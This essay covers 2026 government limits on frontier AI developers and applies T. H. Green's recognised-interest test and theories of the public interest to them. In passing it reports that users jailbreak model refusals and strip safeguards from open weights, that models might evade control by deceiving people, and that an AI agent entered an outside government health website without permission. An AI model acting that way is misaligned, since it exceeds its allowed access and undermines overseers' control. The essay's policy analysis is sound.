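# Who may constrain AI developers: public-interest justifications for limits on frontier AI release

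## Frontier AI developers and the ways they can be constrained

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program, look for faults in software and do many other tasks it was not specifically built for. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank in Washington, the name usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop such models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

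In 2026 governments began to limit what some frontier AI developers could do with particular models. Both supporters and opponents of such limits often appeal to the public interest, meaning an interest that people share as members of a public.

The term "frontier model" has no fixed definition. The think tank defines it as a model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, so a model leaves the class as better ones arrive. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines it as a highly capable model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The paper stresses the word "could" so that rules would apply before anyone had confirmed the danger. As a first rough marker, it suggests the amount of computation used in training, perhaps 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York's law goes by company size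 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The relative definition leaves open whether a frontier model may threaten the public, but anyone who accepts the definition by danger has already conceded that it may. This is a large part of what the defender of a limit has to show.

### The public-safety argument of 2023

Anderljung and his 23 co-authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They supported government limits because they feared models that could let a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented severity, or evade human control by deceiving people. They argued that three problems make such harms hard to prevent with ordinary rules.

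They called the first problem the unexpected capabilities problem. Some abilities appear quite suddenly as models grow, though other researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are, and no developer can test a model on every task it might perform. Users also extend a model after its release by training it further on their own data, connecting it to other software or finding better ways to prompt it.

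The deployment safety problem is that safeguards do not reliably prevent misuse. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", or ways around the refusals. Developers also often cannot tell a harmful request from a useful one, since the same persuasive writing could be used in a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

Frontier models can also proliferate. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one cost vastly less, which meant far more people could misuse such a model than could make one. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its model LLaMa, and within a week users had posted it on several public websites.

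The authors inferred from these problems that rules for known users in sensitive industries, such as hospitals or power companies, would come too late, and that government would have to act while a company develops a model, when it deploys the model, and afterwards. They also thought that self-regulation by the companies was unlikely to be enough.

They cautioned that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have the capabilities in question, and that requiring licences for them might burden developers far more than the risk justified. They also warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. Regulators who know less than the industry are open to capture, in which the regulated companies shape rules to serve themselves, and even expert regulators can end up strengthening the leading companies. That last caution deserves some weight because several of the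 authors worked at such companies.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that free societies have a "legitimate interest" in limiting catastrophic misuse of very new technologies, but he thought a central government regulator was poorly suited to this. He wanted government-licensed private bodies to certify developers who chose to take part, and to offer them protection from certain lawsuits in return. He and Anderljung's group largely agree about what the public has at stake but disagree about who should protect it.

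### Building, release and control

A limit can bear on a developer at three stages.

Building covers training and the company's own use of the model. Anderljung and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that this is only the company's private business. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Staff and hired testers may already be using it, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models never go on sale, because the company uses them to make other things that it sells. They therefore considered a licence for development as well as for deployment. The development licence might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. As precedents, they noted that in the United States an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government.

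Release means making a model available outside the company, whether to a few users or to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Mythos too dangerous for general release and gave it only to the US government and a few dozen technology and security companies, according to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq. In June it released Fable 5, essentially the same model with added safeguards, to the public. A developer can go further and publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then run or change the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

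A developer that releases a model's weights openly makes its later choices all at once. Ball noted that malicious users who have the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power, and that the developer often has no feasible way to monitor use. In 2025 he still thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but he warned that this could change. Anderljung's group also called open release an important public good, but advised holding back potentially dangerous models until someone could show that release was safe. On either view, a limit on the developer of an open-weight model has to come before release to achieve much.

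Control covers who monitors a model, who can withdraw it, and who may use it and for what, once people outside the company have access. The developer holds these powers by default. Anthropic, for instance, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect attempts to defeat the safeguards. Governments have begun to claim some of these powers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments can also oppose the limits a developer sets itself. When Anthropic tried to keep the US military from using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully automated killing, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk.

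A limit burdens different people depending on the stage at which it applies. A limit on building a model first affects the developer. A limit on release disappoints people who hoped to use the model, and withdrawing it disrupts people who have already arranged their work around it.

### From disclosure to prohibition

A constraint, in the sense that matters here, is any limit on building, releasing or controlling a model. Constraints differ in how much of the decision they take out of the developer's hands. From mildest to most severe:

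1. Disclosure. The developer must report what it is doing and otherwise decides for itself. California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
2. Audit. An outsider checks whether the developer does what it claims or what the law demands. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.
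3. Pre-release review. An outside body examines the model before the public can use it. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days for this.
4. Restricted access. The developer may release the model, but only to some people. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to.
5. Suspension. The developer must withdraw a model for the time being, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after a US order of 12 June 2026.
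6. Prohibition. The developer may not do the thing at all. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would in effect allow a federal agency to ban fully automated AI research.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and allowing serious harm if they wait. They see a disclosure law like California's as a way to make companies produce the evidence for later and perhaps stricter rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires faster reporting. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for a company with enough revenue to be covered by the law.

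Audits and reviews both have an outsider examine the model, but only a review gives someone the power to block its release. In June, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described a federal bill that relied on private audits after training. It said the bill did not amount to licensing because it gave no agency a veto over release. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, regards this as the central defect of such bills, since nobody has to decide, before the public gets a model, whether to block it. He argues for a mandatory review with that power and compares it to the checks on cars, medicines and nuclear technology.

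A severe constraint can also be voluntary. The companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, although no law requires the audit. The review under the June order is voluntary too. A White House adviser had suggested a licensing system modelled on drug approval, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes how the industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea. The final order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence.

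How voluntary the arrangement remained is disputed. The Center for American Progress argues that after the government forced one company's models off the market, no other company could safely refuse a request, which amounts to de facto licensing. This inference is plausible, but it depends on what companies feared, and OpenAI described its restricted launch as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government. Outsiders had little evidence for checking either account. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October the administration had still not published its review framework, and that outsiders could not say which models it covered.

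A measure's place in the list also doesn't determine how burdensome it is. The government lifted the Fable 5 order on 30 June, after 18 days. A full review under the June order can take longer, but it delays a model that nobody yet depends on.

### Wise, lawful, authorised

Arguments about constraints often run three questions together.

One question is whether a constraint is wise, meaning that it prevents enough harm to justify its drawbacks, compared with the other measures available. Another is whether it is lawful under the existing statutes and constitution. The remaining question is who has the authority to decide the matter and impose the decision on others. Having a good reason for a constraint does not confer that authority. Suppose an engineer secretly disables a rival company's model because he believes it is dangerous. Even if he is correct about the danger, he had no authority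 to decide for everyone who used the model.

Legality and authority diverge less often, since law is the usual way of giving a body authority, but they sometimes do. A legislature could pass a valid statute that let the three leading developers decide who else may train a frontier model, and many people would deny that those companies had any right to that power. Conversely, a state legislature may have a strong claim to speak for its residents but be barred by federal law from regulating the subject.

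The dispute over Fable 5 shows how people talk past one another when they don't separate whether a restriction is legal, whether it is wise, and what authority government should have to impose it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic treated the directive as legally binding and obeyed it, but called it unwise, arguing that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a widely used model. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", which in its view this action was not. The government defended the directive as wise. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a senior official's claim that the company had responded recklessly to warnings about the model. Legion,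 a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, went to court over the directive, which raised the question of its legality. The Center for American Progress allowed that the action "may have been legitimate" but objected that Congress had never explicitly given the president control over releases.

None of these positions refutes the others. The official could be right about the company's conduct, and the think tank could also be right about the president's powers.

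### Why the matter became practical in 2026

In 2023, proponents of limits on frontier AI conceded that the models they wanted to limit did not seem to exist yet. Then Mythos reportedly found security flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. By November, Singer and colleagues had written that once-hypothetical risks were now documented, citing models that had exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and entered outside databases without permission. In one case, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, got into an Australian government health website that included a portal for Medicare statistics. On 10 November, the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026).

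Governments had also begun to restrict specific models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the June directive unprecedented, and the commentary on Mondaq identified it as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. More restrictions may follow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills before Congress on 4 December that would each let the government block dangerous models, though none had become law.

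Sexton, who favours mandatory review, wrote in August that the catastrophic harms were still theoretical but the capabilities, especially in hacking, were real. Lawmakers are therefore weighing real losses to known companies and their customers against harms that have mostly not happened, and they do so in the name of a public whose members disagree. The nineteenth-century British philosopher T. H. Green thought that a claim of this sort had to rest on a public interest "generally recognised as such". Whether or not he was right, officials can now enforce a limit against a particular company on the ground that the public interest requires it. What must be true for that ground to justify the limit?

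## Green's test: a public interest generally recognised as such

Thomas Hill Green (1836–1882) was an Oxford philosopher, the leading member of the British Idealist movement, and a local politician who campaigned against drink and for a wider vote. Most of his major works were published after his death, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green* (2003). In one of them, *Lectures on the Principles of Political Obligation* (1911), Green asked whether a citizen has any rights against the state. He took his examples from slavery, tariffs, drink and street traffic. This section applies his argument to AI developers, and he might not have accepted every step.

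Green held that a right requires both a person's claim to the free use of some ability and society's concession of that claim, which gives the person the power to act on it. He argued that a claim becomes a claim of right only among people who see one another as equals with a well-being in common, so people outside any such society have powers but no rights. Families and tribes recognised rights before any state existed, so on this view the state did not create them. Its job is to secure rights and reconcile them with one another.

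### The driver and the speed limit

Section 142 deals with people who lose a liberty they are used to. Suppose that the law has let a man drive through the streets at any pace, build houses without regard to sanitation, send his children to work unable to read, and buy or sell alcohol as he pleases. New laws then restrict these things, and he complains that they violate his rights. Green thought the complaint mistaken. In the case of driving, his reasoning runs as follows:

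1. The man's liberty to drive fast was a right only because society recognised it, and society did so with some regard to the well-being of its members as a whole.
2. Society now judges, with the same regard, that the liberty needs a limit.
3. The recognition that made the liberty a right has therefore gone, and the man cannot appeal to that right against the new law.

Long habit makes no difference. People are apt, Green observed, to regard any power they have enjoyed for some time as permanently theirs. But society can have good reasons to change its mind. Conditions may change, or people may notice some part of the common good that they had overlooked. They may also begin to count persons whom they had treated merely as means to the well-being of others. (The children sent to work seem to belong here.)

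Green's argument removes only one objection to the speed limit, that the driver had a right to his speed, and the limit could still be foolish. The argument also covers only laws that refer to the well-being of the members of society as a whole, and Green knew that some laws serve a class. It depends heavily on the claim that society's recognition made the liberty a right. Anyone who thinks that a man owns his property, or has authority over his children, before society recognises these rights will reject the argument.

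### Teaching a slave to read

If social judgement makes rights, a majority could apparently abolish any right by changing its mind. Green raised this difficulty himself in section 143. He asked whether individuals have any rights against the law when most citizens think slavery so necessary that the law forbids anyone to teach slaves to read or to shelter runaways, or think one form of worship so necessary that the law allows no other.

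Green argued that nobody can have a right against society as such, meaning a right to act without regard to its needs or good. But actual states only partly do what a state is for, so their laws do not always bind the citizen. A citizen may claim a right that the law denies, but only if the claim refers to a social good that people already acknowledge. Wanting to do the thing, or having once been free to do it, is not enough.

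Green held that people must already acknowledge the good because a claim of right is addressed to others. Unless they share with the claimant some sense of the good that his action would do, he can express a wish or a conviction but cannot claim a right. Green allowed that a reformer who believed in one God might feel a duty to overthrow the worship of a local god that held an ancient state together. But he denied that the reformer could claim a right to do it, because nobody around him could see any public interest in the change.

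This demand is less strict than the example suggests. It is enough that the citizens show awareness of the good "in their actions and language", even if they are not ready to grant the claim while private interests prevail among them.

In section 144, Green says that a citizen who claims a right against the law must point to "some public interest, generally recognised as such" that is at stake in what he wants to do. He must also show that what stands in his way is the special interest of a class, and not the general well-being, even as his fellow citizens understand it.

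Green thought that a citizen who wanted to teach a slave to read could meet this demand by pointing out that the slave is capable of living in a community with other people, that the citizen's neighbours already acknowledge this in many of their dealings with him, and that society would gain if everyone with that capacity had legally guaranteed rights. When the citizen calls the slave "a man and a brother" and his hearers' consciences respond, that response is the recognition. Green called the resulting right implicit because no law has yet made it explicit.

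Editions differ over which question the formula answers. In the 1911 text, Green asks about laws "founded on imperfect views of social well-being" in general. In the 1999 edition of Green's *Lectures on the Principles of Political Obligation*, he asks only about a citizen whose state forbids the education of slaves. Both editions contain the same formula and the same general principle in section 143 from which it follows, so it is reasonable to extend the formula to other laws. But slavery was an unusually favourable case for Green because it offered a kind of evidence that few disputes over regulation do. People who talked with slaves, gave them orders and relied on their understanding showed every day that they knew what slaves were capable of.

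### Claiming a right and breaking the law

An implicit right to teach the slave does not yet entitle a citizen to do so, though he can press the claim while the law stands. Green thought that citizens should, as a general rule, obey even bad laws, including those that serve a class against the community, while working for their repeal. He reasoned that all rights rest on the public interest, and that the public has more at stake in general obedience than in the particular powers that a class law unfairly withholds.

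Green applied his test even to a smuggler who brings in goods that a law keeps out for the benefit of certain manufacturers. He conceded that such a law may be unfair, but he refused to excuse the smuggler, because the smuggler and his customer both act for their own gain. The law's unfairness does not make that gain a public good. For Green, then, showing that a law serves one class is not enough to justify breaking it.

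Green allowed some lawbreaking, such as helping a runaway slave when the public conscience has come to recognise the slave's capacity for rights but a powerful class blocks any change in the law for its own benefit. Someone who helps in this case is not acting for himself. He acts on the same general sense of right that makes people obey laws, so his example does not threaten their habit of obeying. Green insisted that the public interest here be one the people themselves can understand, and not "some remote philosopher's view of it".

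In section 145 Green considered a harder case, in which no appeal gets any response from the citizens. He argued that the slave still has rights, because he lives as a husband or father, he and others respect each other's possessions, and no state can undo those relations. Since the state refuses the slave membership, he has no obligation to obey its law merely because it is law. The free citizen's position is different, because the state that forbids him to help the slave also upholds many other obligations people have to one another. Green granted that there was truth in the reply that the slave himself, and others who share the idea of a common good, could supply the recognition that fellow citizens refuse.

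But in section 147 he set a limit. Nobody has a right to violate a duty, so if the duty to obey the law outweighs the duty to help the slave, the right to help him lapses. Green thought this would happen if breaking the law was liable to end in general anarchy. By anarchy he meant the loss of the conditions under which people could form any civil order, which is worse than the fall of a particular government. Force would then replace goodwill between them, and he judged this a greater evil than slavery under the regulations of an organised state, though a slave might well disagree. The limit is narrow because most illegal acts do not threaten civil order, and officials who appeal to it would have to show that the act in question does.

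### The recognised-interest test

Green never numbered his conditions, but together they make up what can be called the recognised-interest test. A person who claims a power that the law denies must show that:

1. using the power would serve an interest that people share as members of the public, and not only the claimant's wishes or habits;
2. people generally recognise that interest as a public one, at least in how they talk and act;
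3. the obstacle is the special interest of a class, and not the general well-being as the public itself conceives it.

A person who breaks the law on the strength of such a claim must also show that:

4. breaking the law serves the public interest better than obeying it and seeking its repeal;
5. the motive is not private gain;
6. the breach is not liable to destroy the conditions of civil order.

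A legislature that limits a liberty has a lighter burden. Like the society in section 142, it has to judge, based on the well-being of all members of society, that the liberty now needs regulating. It does not have to prove that the people who object are a selfish class. Someone who defies the law, or claims a power beyond what the law grants, comes under section 144 and has to meet the numbered conditions.

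Green's premises give some reason for the difference. He thought of the state's law as already reconciling people's claims on each other, so a person who departs from it has to find recognition elsewhere. This assumes that the legislature expresses its society's judgement. The assumption is weaker when a single official issues an order.

A statute that obliges AI developers to report incidents, or to submit models for review, fits section 142. By analogy with the driver, a developer cannot object merely because it has always released models when it liked. Supporters of the statute can also cite the security flaws that Mythos reportedly found as evidence that conditions have changed. The developer has a better objection if it can show that the statute serves a class, such as established companies that want to keep out rivals. But on Green's view, that would normally be a reason to seek the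 statute's repeal, not to disobey it.

A statute can also be an honest mistake that serves no class. The developer then cannot show that a class interest stands in its way, so under Green's test it may argue against the statute but has no right to assert against it. That seems acceptable for a reporting duty, but less so for a mistaken ban that closes a company.

Section 144 applies to an employee who discloses a developer's legally protected secrets. If she publishes internal tests showing that a model can help people make weapons, she can name a public interest in safety that nearly everyone recognises, and the company's wish to avoid lost sales is plainly private. But the public may also benefit from laws that protect secrets, so she has to show that in this case they benefit only the company. She would also need to explain why a confidential report to a regulator would not have served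 as well, especially if the published tests could themselves help someone build a weapon. If she sold the documents to a competitor, she would be in the smuggler's position. Where a statute protects disclosures like hers, she doesn't need the test, because she is using a right that the law has already made explicit.

When a developer refuses a government demand, its position depends on whether the demand is legally binding. If an official only makes a request or proposes contract terms, the developer is legally free to decline, and the government is the party seeking a new limit. Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance was such a case, if the company had no legal duty to supply the military on the military's terms.

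A developer that refuses a binding order falls under section 144. A company will find that section's burden hard to meet, because it usually has money at stake in refusing and will struggle to show that it is not acting for gain. When the government ordered Fable 5 offline, Anthropic did not try to meet the burden but obeyed the directive and criticised it in public, which is roughly what Green recommended for laws one thinks bad.

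### Whether a right needs recognition to exist

Green's test depends on his thesis, stated in section 136, that "rights are made by recognition". The political philosopher Gerald Gaus found the thesis compelling but conceded in *Green's Rights Recognition Thesis and Moral Internalism* that it is widely rejected. Critics commonly object that people ought to recognise a right because the person already has it, so recognition cannot create it. The thesis also seems to leave anyone whom others refuse to recognise without rights, and it excludes beings that cannot take part in mutual recognition, as Green accepted in the case of animals.

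H. A. Prichard, a later Oxford moral philosopher, attacked the foundation of Green's theory. In an essay in his collected *Moral Writings*, Prichard (2002) argued that Green's account of obligation was inconsistent with ordinary moral ideas, and that Green had failed to state any sense in which natural rights and duties really exist. He also thought that Green's discussion of why we ought to obey a government made sense only if some obligation did not come from the government's commands.

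Green partly answers this. In section 9 he describes a system of rights that the law should maintain "whether it is so or not", and calls these rights natural because they are necessary to the end that human society exists to realise. In section 145 he says that a slave has rights that the state neither gives nor can take away. So Green did not think that governments make rights. But the more rights he says exist independently of the law, the less clear it becomes what recognition adds to them. His best answer is in section 151, on the right to life and liberty, where he says that a person's capacity for membership of a society is the right "potentially", and that the right becomes actual when a society recognises the capacity and secures the person in using it.

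This distinction brings Green closer to some of his opponents than their labels suggest. Zylberman (2025), in *Dignity and Rights*, classes him with Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham as a conventionalist, who holds that rights are necessarily products of social convention. But Bentham thought that real rights come from real laws, whereas Green thought that a slave has rights against the law. Zylberman's own view is that basic rights exist before anyone recognises them and that recognition completes them, much as salt is soluble before it touches water. This is fairly close to Green's idea of a potential right that recognition makes actual. Nesbitt, in *Recognizing rights*, likewise replies to critics such as Melvin Richter that Green's requirement is subtler than they supposed, especially for the right to life.

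Defenders of the thesis have tried other routes. Gaus (2006), in *The rights recognition thesis*, breaks Green's definition of a right into three elements: a power, its recognition by society or by some other people, and the common good to which they see it contributing. Much of the scholarship had defended the link to the common good, and Gaus set out to defend recognition. He relied on moral internalism, the view that an ideally rational person who knew all the relevant reasons would have some motive to act on his moral obligations. In outline, the argument is:

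1. If one person has a right, someone else has a duty to respect it.
2. Nobody has a duty that could not move him even if he were fully rational and informed.
3. So a claim that the people it addresses could never come to see as binding gives them no duty, and the claimant has no right against them.

Many philosophers accept the link between rights and duties, but those who reject internalism will deny the second premise. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a right requires hypothetical recognition, the acceptance people would give if they were informed and had reflected. This is weaker than Green's claim, since he mostly appeals to actual recognition, which people already show in opinion, conduct or law. Under the weaker requirement, the monotheist reformer might have had a right after all, if his neighbours would have accepted his claim on reflection.

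Martin (2011), in *Natural Rights Human Rights and the Role of Social Recognition*, keeps closer to actual practice, giving recognition a special role both in justifying human rights and in the institutions concerned with them. He takes Green to mean that a society authoritatively affirms some way of acting and takes steps to maintain it. That explains why recognition matters to the right-holder, since a right that nobody upholds gives little protection. It fits Green's view of slaves less well, because he thought they had rights that the law refused to maintain. *Egalitarian Rights Recognition*, a doctoral thesis that builds on Green and Hannah Arendt, therefore separates recognition from enforcement. It also requires that everyone have equal access to the debates in which a society recognises rights, so the rights that an exclusionary society recognises are flawed and less legitimate. This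 answers the fear of majorities well, but a critic will ask whether people are entitled to equal access before anyone recognises that they are, and if so, why other rights cannot exist in the same way.

Derrick Darby, who also defends the need for social recognition, uses the testimony of Benjamin Miller, once a slave in Missouri, to suggest a more radical answer. Miller said, "I had not the rights of man" (quoted from Darby's work in Ivison's *Recognition*). A believer in natural rights has to say that Miller had those rights and that his owners violated them. A recognition theorist can take Miller literally and say that having no rights was a large part of what was wrong with his condition. Green could not have said quite this, since he thought that slaves did have rights. The answer also works only if some grave wrongs are not violations of rights, because otherwise the theorist cannot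 say what Miller's owners did wrong.

For limits on AI, the dispute matters most when someone makes a claim before the public recognises it. An engineer who sees a danger that the public cannot yet understand is in much the same position as the monotheist reformer. Green would allow that she may have a duty to act, and elsewhere he held that a helpless minority could have a duty to resist a bad law if there was no legal way to repeal it. But he would deny her a right until other people could see what was at stake. If rights can exist before they are recognised, she may already have one. So may a developer who is equally convinced that it is entitled to build and release whatever it likes, and public recognition could not then decide between them.

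## What makes an interest public

Green's test requires a public interest, but people who accept the test can still disagree about what makes an interest public. Suppose a new AI model would help most people and ruin a few. Someone who adds up gains and losses might conclude that releasing it serves the public, but anyone who thinks a public interest has to be everyone's interest would deny this.

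Virginia Held sorted accounts of the public interest into three classes in *The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (1970). Preponderance theories equate the public interest with whatever outweighs the rest, such as the largest total of individual benefits. Common interest theories require an interest that all members of the public share. Unitary theories assume that a single true order of values determines what is good for both the community and each member, so nobody's real interest can conflict with the public's.

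Jeremy Bentham's account is a preponderance theory. *The Appeal to the Public Interest* (1973) notes that Held placed Brian Barry's among the common interest theories. John Rawls and Gerald Gaus later asked which reasons citizens owe one another for the rules they impose, and their answers don't fit neatly into any of Held's classes.

### A public of 100 people

Suppose that a public consists of 100 people, and that a developer has finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The developer can withhold the model. It can also release it to everyone at once, or release it in stages, starting with the people who repair software for hospitals and banks. These invented numbers show how much better or worse off each person ends up:

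| Option | 90 people | 10 people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | 0 each | 0 each | 0 |
| Immediate release | +2 each | −15 each | +30 |
| Staged release | +0.2 each | +0.2 each | +20 |

Immediate release produces the largest total (180 − 150 = 30) and would win a vote, since 90 people prefer +2 to +0.2. But it leaves ten people far worse off than withholding the model would. Staged release is the only option that makes everyone better off than withholding, though it leaves 90 people worse off by 1.8 each than immediate release would.

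The option with the higher total may not be the one most people would vote for. If eleven people lost 15 each instead of ten, the total from immediate release would fall to 13, which is less than the 20 from staged release, but 89 people would still vote for immediate release. Nobody is likely to forecast the harm from an unreleased model to within one person in a hundred, so a decision based on the total may rest on a guess.

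Now suppose that nobody knows who the ten losers will be, and each person has an equal chance of being any of the 100. Immediate release then has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 15 = +0.3 for each person, while staged release offers a certain +0.2. A person who is indifferent to risk would choose immediate release. A person who gives losses just 7% more weight than gains would choose staged release. (This assumes that the numbers measure benefits, such as health or income, and do not already reflect how people feel about gambles.)

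The economist John Harsanyi and Rawls both used choices of this kind, in which people don't know their own place in society, to work out what impartial people would want. Harsanyi thought they would maximise average utility, which here would favour immediate release if the numbers measured utility. Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off position, which here would mean staged release, though he was concerned with the basic principles of a society and not with single policies. Not knowing their own place makes the choosers impartial, but it doesn't determine how much risk they should accept.

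### Adding up benefits

Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), called the community a "fictitious body" made up of its individual members, and held that its interest is the sum of theirs. For Bentham, something promotes a person's interest when it adds to his total pleasure or reduces his total pain, and a government measure is good when it tends to increase the community's happiness more than to reduce it. Given these numbers, Bentham would have the developer release the model at once.

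The account is attractive because it doesn't require a public that exists over and above the people, and because it includes people with no influence. Bentham recalled that Alexander Wedderburn, later Lord Chancellor, had called the principle dangerous. Bentham agreed that it was dangerous to any government that existed for the happiness of one man and his favourites.

The most obvious objection is that small gains to many people can outweigh the ruin of a few. *An old debate renewed* (Galston, 2007) describes a more technical objection from economists, many of whom stopped believing that anyone could compare one person's utility with another's. Without such comparisons, the +30 has no meaning. They asked instead whether a policy makes someone better off and no one worse off. Compared with withholding the model, staged release passes this test and immediate release fails it. But almost every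 actual policy makes someone worse off and so fails the test.

A weaker test is whether the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If people can transfer the benefits, immediate release passes, because the 90 winners could give the losers 150 and have 30 left. Galston objects that losers will get little satisfaction from hypothetical compensation.

If each of the 90 winners actually paid 1.7, each of the ten losers would receive 15.3 and everyone would end up with +0.3, which is better than staged release. So the objection to immediate release depends on whether anyone can and will pay. If a cyberattack on a hospital kills a patient, no payment can compensate her, and investigators may never establish that the attackers used the model.

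Held raised a deeper problem for tests that count losers. If the existing distribution is highly unjust, it may be in the public interest for some people to lose. For example, a safety rule makes a company worse off if the company has been saving money by exposing other people to a danger, but that loss hardly shows that the rule is against the public interest.

### The general will and the will of all

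Jean-Jacques Rousseau would have rejected both the sum of individual interests and the majority vote as measures of the public interest. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he distinguished the will of all, which is the sum of what each person wants for himself, from the general will, which aims only at the common interest. In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, he wrote that the general will is what remains of private wills once the pluses and minuses among them cancel out. This is obscure, but the British political philosopher Brian Barry offered a helpful reading.

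Barry (1964), in *The Public Interest*, imagined an industry with a million pounds available for wage increases and a hundred trade unions of a thousand members each. If every union claims the whole sum for its own members, it asks for £1,000 a head, and the claims add up to £100 million. These demands are the will of all. A single union for the whole industry would have no reason to claim more than the million, which comes to £10 a head. This equal division corresponds to the general will. Each worker gets less than he would under the policy that suits him best, but the division serves all of them equally.

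Barry's example also explains Rousseau's fear of factions. What a union wants is general among its members but particular in relation to the industry. Likewise, what an association of AI developers wants is general among its members but particular in relation to the citizens of its country. Rousseau thought there should be no such associations or, failing that, many of roughly equal strength.

A large majority can be a faction too. Rousseau wrote that a will is general more because of the common interest uniting the voters than because of their number. The 90 people who would vote for immediate release because they gain from it are expressing a private interest they happen to share. If they asked what would benefit all 100, they would have to choose staged release.

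Rousseau also required an act of the general will to bind or favour all citizens equally, so it cannot pass judgement on a particular person. By this standard, a statute that required staged release from every developer could express the general will. Rousseau would instead have classed an order against one company's model, such as the directive that took Fable 5 offline, as an act of government, which has to apply some general law to a particular case.

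Rousseau admitted that the people can be deceived about their own good. This has worried liberals ever since, because a ruler may claim to know the general will better than citizens do. Galston recalls that antidemocrats of both left and right treated society as an organism whose parts had harmonious interests, so dissent looked like a disease. On this reading, Rousseau is one of Held's unitary theorists. Barry resisted that reading and thought Rousseau's remarks made good sense as a theory of common interests.

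### The sceptics

By the early 1960s, several American political scientists had concluded that the phrase "public interest" had no usable content. Glendon Schubert denied that any theory of the public interest was worthy of the name. Frank Sorauf called the earlier discussion "semantic chaos", since writers could not agree whether they were defining a goal, a process or a myth. Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom suspected that the phrase often meant only the speaker's own view of desirable policy.

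Galston's history suggests how these complaints fit together:

1. A society consists of individuals and groups whose interests conflict.
2. Almost every policy therefore serves some of them at the expense of others.
3. No objective method exists for adding up their gains and losses or for ranking their values.
4. So a person who says that a policy is in the public interest is reporting no fact about it, but only expressing approval.

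Some evidence supported the charge of confusion. When the philosophers Wayne Leys and Charner Perry surveyed 75 lawyers, philosophers and social scientists about the phrase, they received radically different answers. Some equated the public interest with the aim of any duly authorised government action. On that definition, an order to withdraw a model serves the public interest as long as an authorised official issued it, and critics cannot use the phrase against the government. Others equated it with the results of proper procedures. Galston replies that people cannot decide which procedures are fair without some view of what the procedures are for. The confusion has not gone away. *Where it all starts*, a study of the public interest in lobbying, still distinguishes five conceptions: formal, substantive, realist, aggregative and procedural.

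Both sides in disputes about AI appeal to the public interest, as a sceptic would expect if people used the phrase only to express approval.

Barry accepted that much of the writing on the subject was confused, but he pointed out that people who can use a concept well may still talk rubbish about it. He then attacked the definition of an interest that the sceptical argument relied on. J. D. B. Miller, a political scientist whose work Barry criticised in detail, had said that an interest exists when a group of people shows a common concern about something. By that definition, nobody can have an interest without knowing it, and a public interest exists only when the whole public cares about the same thing, which Barry agreed seldom happens.

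But he argued that people don't ordinarily talk about interests in this way. They say that someone is mistaken about his own interests. They distinguish the National Farmers' Union, which defends its members' interests, from a group that campaigns for a cause. A person can also admit that a policy would be in his interest but still oppose it because he thinks it unfair.

Barry therefore proposed that a policy is in someone's interest if it increases his opportunities to get what he wants, whatever that may be. This leaves each person to judge what he wants, but not necessarily which policy will help him get it. Barry gave the example of a radio talk in which President Roosevelt invited Americans to judge the recovery by their own debts, bank accounts and working conditions. Barry thought people could do that without knowing much about deficit financing. A translator can tell whether losing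 access to a model has slowed her work, but she may not know whether its release made her bank easier to rob.

On this definition, a policy can be in the public interest even if some people oppose it. Opponents may be mistaken about what the policy will do, may be comparing it with an irrelevant alternative, or may have a special interest that outweighs, for them, the interest they share with everyone else.

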